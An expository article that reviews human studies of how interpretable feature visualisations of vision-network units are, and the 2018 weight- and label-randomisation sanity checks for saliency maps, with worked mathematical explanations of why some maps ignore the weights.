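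Experiment II, which had only random channels, gives a sense of how much such scores can vary. In the same layout, accuracy with synthetic references was ten points lower than in Experiment I. The absence of hand-picked channels accounts for at most 4.5 of those points. Even if viewers in Experiment I had been right every time on the nine hand-picked channels, their overall score of 82 per cent would mean they scored 77.5 per cent on the random ones. The rest of the drop must come from different channels, different viewers or chance.

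The choice of query images may also have hidden a difference between hand-picked and random channels. Of 50,000 photographs, one query image was among those that activated the channel most and the other among those that activated it least, so a vague idea of the channel was often enough to tell them apart. With natural references, viewers were already right 92 per cent of the time, which left little room for hand-picked channels to do better. All nine hand-picked channels came from one branch of one network, so the result may not hold for other branches or networks.

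Viewers can choose correctly even when a picture is hard to interpret. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when viewers got a channel right, and couldn't explain how the viewers had done it. A patch of colour or a texture may be enough. They also asked viewers to rate how intuitive the feature visualisations were for three hand-picked channels. The ratings varied greatly from person to person and were neutral on average. So hand-picked and random channels could differ greatly in readability despite the small gap in accuracy, and a gallery of hand-picked channels might misrepresent how readable channels usually are.

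### Covering part of a photograph

The 2017 article recommended optimised images partly because they can isolate the cause of a response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens to the response when the cause is hidden.

The experimenters took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy with a flat colour. They placed the square to keep the channel's activation as high as possible in one copy and make it as low as possible in the other. Viewers had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. For a channel that responds to dogs' heads, for instance, the correct copy is the one in which the head is still visible.

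The test covered 18 channels, drawn at random from two branches of nine layers. Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% |
| Nine natural examples, five natural examples with four feature visualisations, or natural examples blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63 per cent, as did always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied patch. Inattentive workers are unlikely to explain the small benefit, because the two lead researchers scored only one to six points higher on the same task.

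Viewers may have understood more about the channels than their low scores suggest. A square patch may cover only part of what activates a channel, and in some trials the two copies had similar activations. Accuracy tended to rise when the activations were further apart. But these problems affect all five conditions, so they can't easily explain why feature visualisations had no advantage over photographs.

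Scores varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference. One channel scored clearly below chance, most were close to chance or just above it, and a few scored high. Hand-picking could therefore matter a lot here, but the experiment did not test whether the channels authors pick are the high-scoring ones.

### Random units from nine networks

Because GoogLeNet might be unusual, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph task again in 2023, with 84 units drawn at random from each of nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of relying on sliding filters. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses from online workers and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. Thirty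 people judged each unit.

Making feature visualisations for so many networks was difficult because the published settings had mostly been tuned for GoogLeNet and worked less well on other networks. In extreme cases, even two units in the same layer needed different settings, so the researchers wrote a procedure that searched for suitable ones for each unit. They gave up on the vision transformers because the only available method added large-scale noise to the images, which were unintelligible without it. So the picture quality in the 2017 gallery depends partly on the network as well as on the choice of channels.

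With natural examples as references, viewers were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Neither bigger networks nor larger training sets gave better scores, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Feature visualisations were less helpful than natural examples for all seven networks that had them. They worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but natural examples still helped much more.

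These scores again come from extreme query images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme ones for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions. They took the exciting photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from the 95th and the 85th, and made the other photograph less extreme in the same way. Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, even though only one photograph in a hundred excites the unit more, and it kept falling at the lower percentiles. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to 50 per cent at the 99th percentile. The researchers left these references out of the harder tests because the scores were already fairly low with the most extreme photographs.

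One objection is that the references still came from the very top of the activation range. If a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to another lower down, the references would illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top. This is evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because two kinds of image can form one smooth hump if their activations overlap, and the harder tests used other networks.

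A feature visualisation that helps viewers recognise the photographs that activate a unit most may be a poor guide to the rest of the unit's behaviour. Units that were easy with extreme photographs were not reliably easy with moderate ones, at least with natural references. Comparing hand-picked and random units at the 99th percentile could therefore give quite a different result from the comparison in Experiment I.

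### Scoring every unit without viewers

By the 2023 study's estimate, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the viewers with a program that uses a measure of how similar two images look to people. Its scores correlate well with the human ones and, according to the Brendel Group's accompanying interactive page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reproduce the human ranking of the networks.

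A program can score every unit's interpretability, so nobody has to choose which ones to test. The scores have a long lower tail. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the differences between networks in the 2024 study came mainly from the units in this tail, which were very hard to interpret. They connect the tail to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

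A long lower tail would fit the small gap in Experiment I. If most units are about equally easy, hand-picked units can't be much easier than typical ones, and a gallery mainly leaves out the worst units. A random sample of 36 channels would contain only a few of those. However, the automated score approximates human answers to the two-photograph task, so it is only as informative as that task.

### Right answers without informative references

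Colin and colleagues suspected that viewers often solve the task by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating reference images all show corn and so does one of the query images, a viewer can choose the other query image without knowing what strongly activates the unit.

To test this, they reused trials from the 2023 study for two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so viewers who relied on them should have scored at chance. Viewers scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 viewers, 95 per cent interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (46 viewers, 51.3 to 55.9).

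The original scores had been 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order. But the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. The usual correction for guessing also takes into account that a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement:

$$\frac{0.83-0.60}{1-0.60}\approx0.575\qquad\qquad\frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536}\approx0.569$$

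The two networks are practically tied by this measure, so it is safer to conclude that the original three-point lead is not evidence that either network is easier to interpret.

Elimination can't account for all the earlier results. In Experiment II, viewers who saw one strongly activating picture and no weakly activating ones still scored 64 per cent with a feature visualisation and 73 per cent with a photograph. One could also argue that knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is part of understanding it. But elimination is a problem for the comparison of hand-picked and random channels, because it would help viewers most where the strongly activating pictures made no sense to them, and so narrow any gap between readable and unreadable channels.

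### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that offer no wrong photograph to eliminate. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, training one autoencoder for each network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, where each feature is supposed to stand for one thing. For each of 559 photographs, they tested the three features that contributed most to the network's classification, so they selected features by importance rather than appearance.

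For every feature, viewers saw a feature visualisation, nine natural examples, and heatmaps that marked where the feature was active in those examples. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the heatmap value at that place. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. Then

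$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Colin and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as chance, which is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. Someone who clicks at random has an expected score of $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the mean. This equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the mean. For a feature concentrated in one small spot, 80 per cent of the pixels might be below it, and the random clicker would average 0.35. The scale is therefore somewhat harsher on concentrated features.

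In the second task, viewers described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score how well each description fitted the parts of the natural examples where the feature was most active. They call this score plausibility, and its chance level is 0.19. They also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

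The study covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large general datasets and then used for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The results below come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people and are medians, except for confidence.

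| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of similar size on both tasks. Networks with more concentrated features also tended to score higher, despite the harsher scale. The 2023 study looked for a similar pattern among the units of convolutional networks and found no reliable one. Six networks are too few to resolve the disagreement.

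Viewers were most confident about DINOv2, yet it came last for clicking and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people named confidently but wrongly, according to the plausibility score. Readers of a gallery can easily make this kind of error because they get no feedback on the names they think of. Similarly, in the 2023 study, confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network with natural references, but for at most two networks with feature visualisations.

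The word "wrongly" needs some caution here, since nobody knows a feature's true name. A low plausibility score means only that the description matched the images poorly according to CLIP. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other networks that compare images with text, and ViT-S and ViT-B ranked above the foundation models every time. This supports the ranking, but it can't confirm that any particular name was wrong.

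We also can't tell from the study how much the feature visualisations helped, because viewers always saw them together with natural examples and heatmaps. In the 2021 test with covered photographs, people who saw a mixture of feature visualisations and natural examples did no better than people who saw natural examples alone. The natural examples and heatmaps may have provided most of the help in this study too.

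## The 2018 test: randomising a network's weights and labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other shuffles the labels it learns from. Tests with human viewers can show whether a gallery is typical of a network's units, but they can't easily show whether a picture depends on what the network has learned.

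### An untrained edge detector

Their paper opens with three photographs, each shown next to an edge detector's output and the maps that common saliency methods produce for Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The edge detector's output looks much like several of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. It also seems to highlight whatever matters for the class, since a bird's outline shows where the bird is.

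The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked similar to the old ones, so the areas between the edges had contributed little to how these maps looked.

A faithful saliency map might closely follow the edges in an image, so looking like an edge drawing doesn't make a map wrong. One conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues wasn't surprised by the resemblance, because networks process edges and shapes too. Another noted that the maps only somewhat resemble edge drawings, and that the differences could reflect the network. An edge detector is useless as an explanation because its output would be the same for any classifier, or with no classifier at all.

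This reason can be stated more exactly. Let $E(x,\theta)$ be the map that a method produces for photograph $x$ and a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be a different set of weights. If

$$E(x,\theta)=E(x,\theta')\quad\text{for every photograph }x,$$

then the maps can't help with any question that has different answers for the two networks. Suppose one network recognises boats by their hulls and the other by the water around them. If the method gives both networks the same maps, nobody can use the maps to find out which network relies on the water.

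A method is invariant to a change if its output stays the same when the change is made. Adebayo and colleagues argue that one should reject a method if it has an invariance that conflicts with the task. Some invariances are harmless. If we swap two channels in a layer along with all their connections, the network computes the same scores, so a good saliency map should stay the same too. But randomising the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map meant to explain what it learned should look very different afterwards.

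In their conference slides, Adebayo and colleagues explain that saliency maps are supposed to mark the pixels that are the evidence for a prediction. The marked pixels should therefore change when the prediction changes, and change a great deal when the prediction becomes random.

### Replacing the weights

In the weight randomisation test, the experimenter computes a saliency map for a photograph using the trained network. They then replace some or all of the network's weights with random numbers, compute a new map for the same photograph, and compare the two. Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a bell curve centred on zero with its extremes cut off, and got the same results with numbers spread evenly over a range.

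The test has three versions. Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomisation replaces them layer by layer, from the output layer down towards the image, with a new map after each step, until no learned weights remain. Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of only one layer, which helps to locate the layers that a map depends on. The cascade can't do this alone, because by the time it reaches a middle layer, all the layers above are already random.

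| Network | Trained on | Accuracy on test images | Weights replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ImageNet photographs | 93.9% (correct label among the top five guesses) | Block by block, in 17 stages |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) | 99.2% on MNIST | Layer by layer |
| Multi-layer perceptron (only fully connected layers) | MNIST or Fashion MNIST | 98.7% on MNIST | Layer by layer |
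| Inception v4 | X-rays of children's bones, to predict age in months | Not reported | All at once |

For Inception v3, each stage randomises a block's filter weights, its biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) and the variables that rescale its outputs. Adebayo and colleagues start with the final layer, which outputs the class scores. The next eleven stages go down from mixed_7c to mixed_5b through the Inception blocks, which combine filters of several sizes. The last five randomise the ordinary convolutional layers nearest the image. The predictions are useless after the first stage because a random final layer scrambles the class scores, although the sixteen blocks below it still have their trained values.

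The researchers compared the maps by eye and with several measures. They computed rank correlation with and without absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they also used SSIM and a comparison of histograms of gradients. The histogram method divides each map into 16-by-16-pixel cells, records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell, and correlates the results. Two maps with the same outlines can score high on this measure even if one is much brighter.

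The researchers rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1 before comparing them. A map whose values had all shrunk a thousandfold would therefore count as unchanged. Rescaling also hides the completeness property of integrated gradients, which is that the scores sum to the change in the output. The researchers accept this because a viewer can't see the property in a picture.

In an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) averaged each point on their curves over 200 ImageNet photographs from ten varied classes, including banjo and scuba diving. That is enough images to average out the quirks of single photographs, but they did not test the other 990 ImageNet classes.

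### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed clearly as the weights became random, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Adebayo and colleagues count these two methods as passing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" at first reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change, however much of the network was randomised. On the X-ray network, guided backpropagation maps with trained weights and with entirely random ones were "virtually indistinguishable", though this comparison shows only one X-ray.

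Adebayo and colleagues later published a correction with their code. Guided backpropagation ignores the weights of the higher layers, but its maps become distorted once the lower layers are randomised too. With every weight random, the map still looks a lot like the photograph. The researchers say their overall findings stand.

The corrected claim is narrower but still damaging. The higher layers turn features such as fur and ears into scores for particular classes. A map that doesn't depend on those layers might show what the lower layers detected in the photograph, but it can hardly show why the network's output was "boxer" rather than "tiger cat". This fits the nearly identical guided backpropagation maps that Selvaraju and colleagues had obtained for those two classes.

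The result for Guided Grad-CAM is less secure. A Guided Grad-CAM map is the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map, so it should be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that this wasn't so in the submitted version. In one example, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, but the Guided Grad-CAM map wasn't. The reviewer thought the Guided Grad-CAM maps were incorrect and that they looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps.

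The published paper still says that Guided Grad-CAM stays the same while Grad-CAM changes. Both could be true if the fine outlines from guided backpropagation dominate the product so much that a change in the coarse Grad-CAM weighting is barely visible. But if the maps contained the kind of error the reviewer suspected, the experiment tested guided backpropagation twice and never tested Guided Grad-CAM.

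Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores are among the highest, alongside those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so it would have failed on SSIM alone. This may be because SSIM tends to rate flat areas near zero as similar, and Grad-CAM maps can have many of them.

### When the picture stays and the signs go

Integrated gradients and gradient times input neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. In the example that Adebayo and colleagues print in full, a photograph of a junco (a small songbird), the maps from both methods look very similar to the originals as the cascade proceeds. The bird is still visible after several blocks have been randomised. Rank correlation with absolute values, SSIM and the histogram measure all reflect this similarity.

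Rank correlation with signs gives a completely different result. It drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Roughly the same regions still have large scores, but whether a given pixel counts for or against the class no longer has anything to do with its original sign. The earlier example of two four-pixel maps that differed only in their signs showed how this can happen. (The next section explains why these methods keep the outline and lose the signs.)

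Other methods should show the same split. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP use their own rules to pass relevance scores back through the network, but for a ReLU network without biases, and with a baseline of zero, both give the same result as gradient times input.

The signed correlation doesn't separate the methods that pass from those that fail. On Inception v3, its curves for gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincide. Only gradients pass, because their maps look different after randomisation while the other two methods' maps look similar, and some of the other measures match that visual impression. Someone who cares only about signs could fairly say that all three pass. In their conference slides, however, Adebayo and colleagues show integrated gradients next to guided backpropagation and answer "No!" to whether the explanations change. That fairly describes the pictures but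 leaves out the signed correlations.

Adebayo and colleagues also changed their conclusion about gradients. In the earlier version, they claimed that networks with random and learned weights produce similar explanations, and they made no exception for gradients. They saw the rank correlation for gradients and integrated gradients fall at first and then stay remarkably consistent through the middle blocks. They didn't say whether they took absolute values, so the two versions are hard to compare. After Sundararajan and Taly criticised the work, Adebayo and colleagues expanded it into the published paper, where they separate signed from absolute correlations and report that gradients pass.

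The split makes it unsafe to judge a map by looking at it. A viewer checks whether the bright area falls on the bird. With integrated gradients, it does so both for a trained network and for one with several randomised blocks that can no longer tell a bird from other objects. The bright outline is therefore very weak evidence that the network learned anything about birds.

Suppose the map outlines the object in 90 per cent of photographs when the weights are trained and in 85 per cent when they are random. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely beforehand, and then sees a clear outline, should believe that the network is trained with a probability of

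$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.85}\approx0.51$$

The outline has moved them by about one percentage point. I made up these two rates, but any two rates that are close together will give much the same result, however impressive the map looks.

The choice of colours can make the problem worse. Adebayo and colleagues displayed their maps both as absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative scores. The two colours make a change of sign visible, but absolute values hide the sign, which was the only thing that had changed. Even with two colours, a viewer needs the original map to notice the change. A reader of a paper normally sees one map from one network, and cannot tell which colours other weights would have produced.

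Adebayo and colleagues call this danger confirmation bias. People know there is a bird in the photograph and expect a good classifier to use it, so a map that highlights the bird feels like an explanation.

### Shuffling the labels

The label randomisation test compares two trained networks, which avoids the rather artificial task of explaining a network with random weights that nobody would use. Adebayo and colleagues train one network on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that one handwritten 3 may be labelled "seven" and the next "zero".

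They train the second network until it gives the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of its training images. Since the labels follow no rule, it can only do this by memorising which image has which label. Earlier work by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown that deep networks can do this. On new images, the second network does no better than chance, about 10 per cent with ten classes. The researchers then compute maps for both networks on the same test images and compare the two maps for each image.

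A method that gives the same maps for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels can't explain anything that depends on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on those diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

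"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested the effect of randomising labels on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with a convolutional network and a perceptron, but not on ImageNet. Gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches.

The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time. But for a handwritten 0, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer who saw only this map would probably find it plausible. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit's shape was still easy to see. The researchers think an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

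Digits are an especially easy case for that mistake. The black background of an MNIST image has the value zero, so gradient times input can only highlight the digit. The researchers saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST, but its images also have black backgrounds. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues argued that the real fault is the special treatment of zero, and that this is reason enough to avoid such methods, because black is no more meaningful than grey or white in a natural photograph.

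The same reviewer wasn't fully convinced by the reasoning behind the label test. The features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. This seems quite likely to me on MNIST, because all the images have the same black background and differ only in their strokes. A network has to use the strokes both to recognise a digit and to remember its arbitrary label. A faithful map could therefore mark the strokes whether the network was trained on real or random labels, and failing the test would not count against it. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see some difference, and raised the paper's rating after the authors' reply, but still felt that it lacked a thorough discussion of this test.

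Changes in the maps are also hard to interpret, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starting weights will not give exactly the same maps. Comparing two such networks would show how much of the change comes from the labels, but the published comparison has only one network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. For these reasons, I would rely less on the label test than on the weight test.

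### What failing and passing allow one to conclude

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the network or its training data, such as debugging a network, finding outliers in the data, and explaining the relation between inputs and outputs that the network learned. For example, an engineer can't tell whether a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark in its X-rays from a map that would look the same for a random network.

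A map of features the network could have used is easy to misread as a map of the features it did use. One possible defence of a failing method is that such features might be relevant even if the network didn't use them for this prediction. Kim (2021), a co-author of the test, replies in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds* with an example of four tissue images from a kidney, a lung, a pancreas and a colon. The network uses a dotted texture to recognise cancer, and the map marks this texture in all four images. A doctor reading the maps would conclude that all four show cancer, but the network classified two of them as healthy.

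The failures were observed under particular conditions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used a few networks and familiar photographs, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that the outcome depends on the images and the task, a dispute covered in its own section below.

Passing these tests proves much less about a method than failing them. In a later talk, Adebayo and colleagues said that the checks can't be used to judge whether a method is good, only whether it is invariant. It is easy to invent a useless method that passes. For example, a program could add up all the weights of a network and use the total as the seed for an image of random noise. Any change to the weights would give a completely different image, so the program would do better on both tests than gradients or Grad-CAM, but its images would explain nothing. A reviewer of the 2018 paper similarly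 said that optimising methods for these tests wouldn't take the field much further.

Researchers don't always respect this limit. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with a built-in saliency map and applies the cascading test to it, using rank correlation with absolute values. The maps before and after randomisation had little in common, which the paper takes as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they mark the right regions, since the program that turns weights into noise would also produce dissimilar maps.

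The tests also don't help researchers choose between the methods that pass. Gradients and Grad-CAM both pass, but gradients highlight scattered single pixels while Grad-CAM highlights a coarse patch, and the two can highlight different parts of the same photograph. Adebayo and colleagues listed this choice as an open problem, along with whether developers can debug networks with such maps.

Finally, a saliency map that does not depend on the weights may still contain information about the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. An architecture can process images usefully before any training. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small convolutional network kept its random weights and only a simple classifier on top of it was trained to recognise MNIST digits, with an error rate of 2 per cent. Other researchers have used untrained networks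 to remove noise from photographs and fill in missing parts. A map that stays the same under random weights might therefore show which parts of an image the architecture emphasises by itself. Adebayo and colleagues accept this use, but only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

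## Why some saliency maps barely change when the weights are randomised

A saliency map depends on the photograph and on the network's weights. Randomising the weights doesn't change the photograph, so a map whose visible structure comes mostly from the photograph will look much the same afterwards. This can happen because convolutions pick out edges even without training, because the method multiplies its result by the photograph, or because it changes backpropagation so that the map barely depends on the later layers' weights.

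### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network, in which one 3-by-3 filter slides over a grey image, a ReLU follows, and the output is the sum over all positions. A one-dimensional version with a filter of three weights is enough to show the effect. If the filter applies $w_{-1}$ to the left neighbour, $w_0$ to the pixel itself and $w_1$ to the right neighbour, then

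$$z_p=w_{-1}x_{p-1}+w_0x_p+w_1x_{p+1},\qquad S(x)=\sum_p\mathrm{ReLU}(z_p)$$

Pixel $q$ enters three of these results. It is the right neighbour at position $q-1$, the centre at $q$ and the left neighbour at $q+1$. Let $a_p$ be 1 if $z_p$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so that it records whether the ReLU at position $p$ is on. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_q}=w_1a_{q-1}+w_0a_q+w_{-1}a_{q+1}$$

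The image affects this gradient only through three on-off values. In a flat area all three are the same, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge one of the ReLUs may switch, and the gradient jumps. Here is the filter $(1,-2,1.5)$ on a signal that steps from 1 to 3, and that continues at the same values beyond both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
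| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU on? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right half of the signal is three times as bright as the left, but the gradient is 0.5 in both. Only the three pixels around the step stand out, much as they would in the output of an edge detector.

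Not every filter marks this step. For example, the filter $(1,1,1)$ keeps all the ReLUs on, so it gives the same gradient everywhere. If the three weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, about 22 per cent of filters will mark the step, or about 14 in a layer of 64. Randomising the weights again changes which filters mark the step, but not where the step is.

In two dimensions, the gradient at a pixel depends on nine on-off values around it, so a single filter can produce at most 512 different gradients. Adebayo and colleagues applied gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation to this small network, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

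They suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds for stacked layers. It can't fully explain the behaviour of plain gradients, since gradient maps of a deep network changed clearly in the 2018 test. The small network gives every position the same weight in the final sum, but in a deep network the layers above send a different signal $r_p$ back to each position, so each $a_p$ in the gradient formula becomes $a_pr_p$. If those signals are random and of both signs, the flat areas fill with speckle that hides the edge. For edges to stay visible through many random layers, something has to stop the signals from cancelling.

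### Multiplying by the photograph

Gradient times input preserves the photograph in a simpler way. In a linear model the gradient is the weights $w$, so random weights give a map of white noise. Gradient times input, like integrated gradients with a black baseline, gives $x\odot w$, which is a noisy copy of the photograph $x$ when the weights are random.

To see how far the photograph dominates, Adebayo and colleagues kept it fixed and multiplied it by random vectors in place of the gradient. As Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, put it, two such products are visually quite similar even though the vectors have nothing to do with each other. Six pixels across the stroke of a handwritten digit show why:

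| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| First random gradient | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Second random gradient | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| First product | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Second product | 0 | 0 | −1.17 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0 |

Both products are blank in the background and show the stroke in the same place. Their signs agree at only one of the three stroke pixels.

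We can also work out what rank correlation would report. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels belongs to equally bright strokes, the rest are zero, and the two random gradients are independent. If tied pixels share their average rank, the expected correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is, for a large image,

$$\rho_{\text{abs}}\approx\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

For a digit that covers a fifth of its image, the correlation is 0.98 when the signs are removed and averages 0 when they are kept. The 2018 test showed this split between unsigned and signed maps for gradient times input and integrated gradients.

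Photographs contain few pixels that are exactly zero, so the effect is weaker for them, but bright areas still tend to get larger products than dark ones. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients doesn't remove the effect. With a white baseline, white pixels go blank and dark ones show up.

The product still has some merit, because in a linear model $w_ix_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. A black pixel adds nothing, whatever its weight, so when the map of a random linear model shows the outline of a digit, it correctly marks the only pixels that could have contributed. But a viewer could have learned this from the image alone. The map's information about the weights is all in the signs and relative sizes of the products within the outline, which are the hardest part of the map to judge by eye.

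### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

A backward pass needs a starting signal, which selects a class or a neuron, and a record of the forward pass. The record identifies which ReLUs were on and, for max-pooling layers, which of several neighbouring values was the largest and went through. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) held this record fixed in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and started from the most active neuron, then a random one, then a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer.

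The pictures barely changed, especially when the pass started in a deep layer. This was true for the plain gradient, for guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, and for the older deconvolutional network method, which drops negative signals but ignores which ReLUs were on. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the record matters much more than the choice of neuron.

Their result helps explain what happens in the cascading test. Randomising the top layers changes the signal passed back to the lower layers. It does not change the lower layers' record, because the photograph passes through them before it reaches the random weights. A map that depends mainly on that record will therefore stay almost the same.

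The finding about plain gradients seems to conflict with *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018). Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the two gradient maps were much further apart than the two guided backpropagation maps. Both findings may be right, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues measured distances between pixel values. Two gradient maps can form a similar fuzzy cloud over the same object and still differ at most individual pixels.

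Nie and colleagues also explain why guided backpropagation gives such clean pictures. They consider a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer of random weights. Let $y$ be a filter-sized patch of the photograph. At this patch, the guided backpropagation map adds up only the filters that responded positively to $y$ and have a positive weight towards the chosen class.

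Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond positively to $y$ all lean towards it. When many of them are added up, whatever is not in the direction of $y$ cancels out. If the weights have standard deviation $c$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The average is a faint copy of the patch. Putting all the copies back in their places roughly reproduces the original photograph, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The plain gradient also uses the filters with negative weights towards the class, so it subtracts about as many copies as it adds and leaves noise.

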